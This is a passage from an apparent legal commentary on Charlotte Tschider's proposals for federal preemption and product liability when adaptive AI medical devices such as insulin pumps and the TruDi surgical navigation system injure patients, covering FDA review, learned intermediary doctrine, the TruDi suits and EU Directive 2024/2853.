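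*Buckman*, in which the Supreme Court rejected claims of fraud on the FDA, creates another difficulty. To show that the FDA skipped something, a patient needs the company's application and its letters to the agency. If the patient then argues that the FDA missed the problem because the company hid it, the case starts to look like the claims the Court rejected. Tschider could reasonably reply that the patient is suing over a negligent design, and that the FDA's files matter only because the maker has claimed preemption. But companies that wanted to be able to prove later what the FDA had reviewed would still have a reason to send it the excess paperwork that worried the Court in *Buckman*.

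In recent cases about approved devices, courts have shown little interest in investigating the quality of FDA review. In *Wieder v. Advanced Bionics*, fluid allegedly leaked into a child's cochlear implant and short-circuited it. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most of the claims, according to Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025). Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder* reports that the district court adopted nearly all of the recommendation. The design claim failed, but three negligence claims survived.

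Patients have also argued that device preemption is weaker after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A Missouri federal court rejected this argument, as *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express-Preemption Defense* (Cooper, Hogan and Blair, 2025) explains.

The design inquiry would be most useful for devices in the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which Congress created in 2016 to speed up promising treatments. Johnson counts almost 1,200 designated devices by August 2025, of which at least 160 had reached the market. Designated devices still go through 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval, but the FDA can accept more flexible studies and let companies collect some of the data after sale. The iLet had this designation, according to ADCES's *FDA Approves iLet Bionic Pancreas*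 (2023). Because the FDA cleared it through 510(k), *Riegel* does not protect its maker.

A breakthrough device with premarket approval could receive a lighter review and still be protected from lawsuits. Johnson thinks courts will probably preempt claims over at least some of these devices, and argues for looser preemption and closer FDA supervision for them. Tschider's structural inquiry would miss this problem because the device has full approval on paper. Her design inquiry could catch it by showing which questions the FDA had postponed.

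### Has the device changed since approval?

For the technology inquiry, Tschider relies on a footnote in Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Riegel*, which noted that the Court had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval. Tschider suggests two ways a court could use this unresolved question. It could treat a materially changed device as if it had been cleared through 510(k), which she calls a "legal fiction". Or, if the manufacturer failed to file a required supplement to its premarket approval, the court could find that the FDA never reviewed the version that hurt the patient.

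The argument about missing supplements is much stronger. A maker that fails to file a required supplement has broken a federal rule, so the patient may have a parallel claim even without a new test. The legal fiction conflicts with how the law treats changes to approved devices, which go through supplements, not 510(k). The Sprint Fidelis decision also shows that a supplement can preempt design claims.

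Making the company prove that an adaptive device has not changed makes sense, because the company has the records. But Tschider would apply the presumption to "most neural networks", and a neural network can be locked so that it does not learn in use. A better presumption would depend on whether the particular device does.

Even then, it can be hard to say what has changed in a device like the iLet, whose doses are supposed to change as it learns about the patient. If a similar device had premarket approval, the maker would say that it was working as approved when the injury happened. The patient could answer that the trial lasted 13 weeks, and that after five years the software had learned settings nobody had tested. Under *Riegel* the maker would probably win, since the complaint is about a method of learning that the FDA approved. Tschider doesn't settle whether "technology" means the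 method or what the software has learned so far, so her test could favor either side.

Companies also change their devices deliberately. The FDA cleared a change to the iLet's pump in June 2023, a month after the original clearance, and cleared the dosing software again that September. An April 2026 entry in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database shows another clearance for the pump, this time with a predetermined change control plan. In such a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

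When a maker changes a device under a plan, the FDA has examined the proposal and the test method but not the finished version or its results, so whether it has "reviewed" the change depends on what counts as a review. For a device with premarket approval, courts would probably treat the plan as part of the approval and hold that design claims about changes within it are preempted. Tschider's test would allow courts to distinguish among those changes. If a plan lets the maker raise a dose limit from 3 units to 4 after a specified trial, the FDA has considered nearly everything that matters, but if it lets the maker retrain the software on new data and check its overall accuracy, much less is known about how the new version will treat a particular patient.

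These plans could also help patients under existing law. A plan sets written limits for one device, which is the kind of specific requirement that even the Eighth Circuit wants. If a maker goes beyond the plan or skips a promised test, an injured patient should have a good parallel claim, provided the patient can get a copy of the plan.

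## Who should pay when an AI device injures a patient, and what has the article added to that debate?

A patient who gets past preemption still has to prove a case. Tschider ends her 2021 article by listing questions about that next stage, which she does not try to answer. They include how responsible a manufacturer is for an algorithm nobody can interpret, what happens if the patient made a mistake while operating the device, and whether the patient can get evidence when the software is complex and the company calls it a trade secret. She expects particular trouble with proximate cause, the rule that a defect must have led to the injury closely enough for the law to hold the manufacturer responsible. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) covers most of these questions for AI products in general.

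### An overdose of insulin

Suppose an insulin pump with adaptive software has adjusted to a patient's needs over two years. One night it delivers far too much insulin, and the patient has a seizure that causes brain damage. The FDA cleared the pump through its 510(k) process, so preemption is unlikely to block a lawsuit. The company that sells the pump licensed the dosing software from a start-up.

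Product liability covers only products, so the patient's lawyer first has to ask whether the software is one. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, defines a product as tangible property, plus other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Software built into a pump probably qualifies. If the same software ran on a phone and told the patient what dose to inject, a court might call it a service, and the patient would have to prove negligence. Tschider finds the case law unsettled and would apply product liability to both versions.

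She also finds it odd that the FDA can regulate diagnostic software as a medical device while a court may decide it isn't a product. Barbara Evans and Frank Pasquale treat FDA regulation as a reason for courts to call such software a product. Sharkey also favors a product liability framework for AI. This is surely the better view for insulin software, since an overdose does the same damage whichever machine the code runs on.

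To decide whether a design is defective, most states weigh its risks against its usefulness. Under the Restatement, the patient must also show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk at reasonable cost. Tschider considers this one of the hardest things for a patient to prove. Companies keep their designs confidential, and outsiders can't take software apart as they could a ladder.

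It would be very hard for the patient to propose a better neural network, but an engineer could instead propose a fixed limit on overnight insulin, enforced by simple code outside the part that learns. The iLet's 3-unit limit on automatic corrections suggests this is practical. The maker might reply that a limit low enough to prevent this overdose would leave other patients with dangerously high glucose. A jury could weigh the evidence on that without anyone explaining how the network works. Diagnostic software is harder, because there is no obvious limit that would prevent a wrong answer.

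Foreseeability also seems easier to establish for medical devices than for AI in general. Tschider quotes the law professor Andrew Selbst, who expects that, with AI, "foreseeable cases will be the exception." She suggests that courts ask which party was best placed to discover the danger, which will usually be the developer. An overdose is the most obvious hazard of an insulin pump, so the maker shouldn't escape liability merely because it couldn't have predicted the exact settings the software would learn.

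The main difficulty is proving cause. The pump's records may show the dose and the glucose readings but not why the software chose that dose, and the maker can blame a faulty sensor, unusual exercise or a skipped meal. The Restatement helps somewhat by letting a jury infer a defect from the circumstances if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only because of a defect and other causes don't fully explain it. Tschider relies heavily on this rule and on a related doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). She is probably too optimistic about this inference in diabetes cases, since people who inject their own insulin also have dangerous lows. A huge dose after normal readings would support the inference, but a slightly high dose on a night when something else could have caused the low would not.

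An expert could also feed the recorded readings back into the software to see whether it repeats the mistake. This works for an adaptive pump only if someone saved what the software had learned by that night. Tschider would require developers to keep design documents for at least ten years, but those might not include one patient's settings.

To help patients get such records, Tschider wants judges to base the scope of discovery on the system and on the company's role in designing it and control over the live version. A company could not withhold documents solely because they are secret, though the court could protect them. She also wants judges to accept a looser account of causation in early motions. This makes sense when a company moves to dismiss before the patient has seen any documents. She would extend it to summary judgment, but discovery has usually finished by then, so lack of access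 is a weaker reason to accept a looser account.

The patient could instead argue that the overdose resulted from a manufacturing defect. On this theory, the pump departed from its intended design over two years of learning, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. The maker would answer that the pump was designed to learn. Tschider points out that when software never stops learning, its design and manufacture never end, yet the law applies different standards to the two. Two courts could reach opposite results on the same overdose if they classified the defect differently.

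Finally, the maker may say that the patient ignored an alarm. In a minority of states, any fault by the patient defeats a negligence claim. Most other states reduce the damages by the patient's share of the blame, and some of them award nothing once that share passes half.

### Warnings that go to the doctor

The patient might also sue over the device's warnings. In most states the manufacturer would invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, under which it meets its duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Tschider traces the term to *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals decision, and cites *Larkin v. Pfizer*, a 2004 Kentucky case, for the usual reasons behind the doctrine. Under that reasoning, the doctor is better placed to give a warning and makes an independent medical judgment, manufacturers have no effective way to reach patients, and a duty to warn patients directly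 would interfere with the doctor-patient relationship.

Tschider slightly overstates the doctrine when she describes it as preventing patients from suing over warnings, because a patient can still argue that the maker failed to warn the doctor properly. Her main point, as in the CorPath example, is that a doctor can't warn patients about a risk that is hidden from the doctor too.

But if the maker knew of the danger and kept it from doctors, the doctrine does not protect the maker, so abolishing it would help the patient little. If nobody could have known of the danger, a warning addressed to the patient would have left it out too. Abolishing the doctrine would again help little, and the patient would have a better claim about the design. Doctors also don't need to understand an algorithm to use a warning about it. A maker could tell them that the pump keeps adapting, that its trial lasted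 13 weeks, and that they should check the doses again after a year.

The doctrine has a different weakness with pumps. Patients run these devices themselves every day, using a manual and on-screen alerts that come straight from the manufacturer, so it is hard to argue that the company cannot reach them. This seems a stronger reason for a direct duty to warn than the opacity of the software, and it would also apply to a locked pump.

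### The person in the loop

In her 2024 article, Tschider worries more about what companies expect users to catch than about what doctors can explain. Using a definition from Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, she describes a "human in the loop" as a person involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. This person might prevent an accident, but the company can also blame them afterward for not stepping in, so Tschider calls such people liability shields. The people who can make the product safer are outside the loop, choosing the data, designing the system and testing it.

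Contracts give manufacturers further protection from liability. A manual tells the user to supervise the machine, and the warranty or terms of sale refer to the manual and limit the manufacturer's liability. If the user fails to supervise the machine, the manufacturer has a contractual defense and can also blame the user. Tschider's main example is Tesla, whose manuals told drivers using its driver-assistance features to stay alert and be ready to take over. Tesla won two trials in 2023 after blaming the drivers. But in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

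Medical device makers can also blame users. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, describes at least 16 reports to the FDA that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the agency that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It later said that it had reviewed all 16 reports and found only one missed event, and that no patient was harmed. User confusion may well be the correct explanation, but if many users misread a display in the same way, the display may be badly designed.

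Tschider argues that courts should refuse to enforce contracts that shift liability for AI to an individual, but should still enforce those between sophisticated companies. She gives three reasons. People can't effectively supervise a system they don't understand and are inclined to trust. Developers often add a human as a safeguard without designing the system for one. And if the human takes the blame, the developer has less incentive to fix the product. The argument is persuasive for a sleeping pump user, who can't supervise anything, but less so for a surgeon, who is trained to check instruments against anatomy and can stop the operation.

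### The TruDi lawsuits

Two pending suits in Texas raise many of these problems. They involve TruDi, a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The surgeon Marc Dean used TruDi in sinus operations on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Both women allege that the system's AI contributed to an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and that they had strokes as a result.

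Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool, that Dean warned of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence connecting TruDi or its AI to any injury. Both suits were ongoing when Reuters published its report.

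One complaint alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the AI was added. If the plaintiffs can prove this, the older version could serve as their reasonable alternative design, and they would not need to invent one or explain the algorithm. When a company adds AI to a device already on the market, injured patients can compare the two versions, which they couldn't do with an entirely new product.

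Causation will be harder to prove. In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The increase is large, but such reports are unconfirmed and often incomplete, several can describe one incident, and surgeons may also have used TruDi more often. An FDA recall notice describes a mismatch between the actual position of an instrument's tip and the position TruDi displayed. But the notice doesn't mention AI, and it concerns a curette, a scraping tool, used with particular software versions, while Ralph and Fernihough had balloon procedures.

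The suits also raise the question of whether a doctor paid by a manufacturer can judge its device independently. Dean received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. The payments don't show that Dean did anything wrong. But a court might hesitate to treat a company's consultant as the neutral adviser that the learned intermediary doctrine assumes, as with the doctor in *Dickson v. Dexcom*, whom the manufacturer had also paid.

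### Who should pay?

Tschider would put most of the responsibility on developers, through a federal statute and a new agency, the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Administration. Developers would have to assess risks, test their products and design them to be safe without human supervision, unless they could show that they had properly prepared a person to supervise. A company that bought an AI developer would take on the developer's duties. A company that licensed AI would have to investigate it and would be responsible for the risks it accepted, or for all the risks if it didn't investigate. In the insulin case, the pump company could not simply blame the start-up. Her categories fit Acclarent less neatly, since it says it was only a distributor.

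The statute would define all AI as a product. Tschider calls it "an open question" whether injured people should be able to sue under it, but argues that they should, for much the same reasons she gave for lawsuits in 2021. A patient who showed that the developer had broken a statutory duty, such as the duty to assess risks, would not need to propose an alternative design, but the breach must still have caused the injury. Contractual limits on liability would not protect the developer.

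Tschider says early in her proposal that it avoids strict liability, but she later recommends strict liability for defined high-risk products and for products that keep learning, such as the adaptive pump. The later position helps the pump patient much more, because the maker would be liable for a defect however careful it had been. Deciding what counts as a defect would still be hard, because no pump can predict a person's needs perfectly, and some doses will turn out badly even when the software works as well as anyone could expect. Unless the maker is to be liable for every bad dose, courts would need a standard for acceptable error.

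Tschider also does not fully settle the question of patient fault that she left open in 2021. She says users should not be accountable for mere negligence, but accepts that a plaintiff's unreasonable behavior could defeat a suit. She does not say whether patients injured by devices with premarket approval could use the new right to sue. She would leave enforcement for medical devices to the FDA, with the new agency advising. If Congress gave these patients a federal claim, § 360k would not bar it, because that clause displaces only state requirements. A federal claim would solve the problem in her 2021 article more directly than the three-part test, but Congress would have to pass it. Tschider concedes that her statute may be politically impossible and suggests that courts could meanwhile apply product liability to all AI and relax the rule on alternative designs.

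Other scholars divide the cost differently. Ryan Abbott, whose proposal Tschider summarizes, prefers a negligence standard when AI does a job that a person used to do. He fears that a stricter rule would discourage even automation that reduces accidents. That concern applies to insulin pumps, because a patient who can't get one must go back to calculating doses by hand. Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen propose enterprise liability, which would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries involving medical AI but shift responsibility to developers who withhold information the hospitals need. Benny Chan would treat physicians, hospitals and manufacturers as a common enterprise that shares liability.

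Hospital liability suits a case like TruDi, because a hospital chooses its equipment and sees enough operations to notice a pattern that no single patient could. Hospital liability does little for someone whose pump fails at home. Chan's approach would spare the patient from working out which company or doctor was at fault, but a doctor might pay for a defect that only the developer could have found. For the pump, the manufacturer should pay first, because it chose the software, profits from it and can collect data from every user. It can then recover the money from the start-up under their contract. The doctor should pay for medical mistakes, such as prescribing the pump to someone who can't use it safely, but not for failing to discover how the algorithm works.

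The European Union has adopted something close to the parts of Tschider's plan that courts could apply without a new agency. Directive 2024/2853, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or its causal link to the injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. An injured pump user in Europe would still have to make a plausible case, but would not lose just because nobody could explain the network.

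### Uses of the 2021 article

The influence of Tschider's 2021 article on this debate is hard to establish. A footnote in a Cambridge University Press volume cites it on preemption. Tschider cites it in 2024 for the limits on device lawsuits, the risk that the FDA will classify AI separately from the machine it controls, and the idea that lawsuits should compensate patients when regulation fails to prevent an injury. Her proposed statute does not use the article's three-part test, and these citations are not evidence that any court or other scholar has adopted it.
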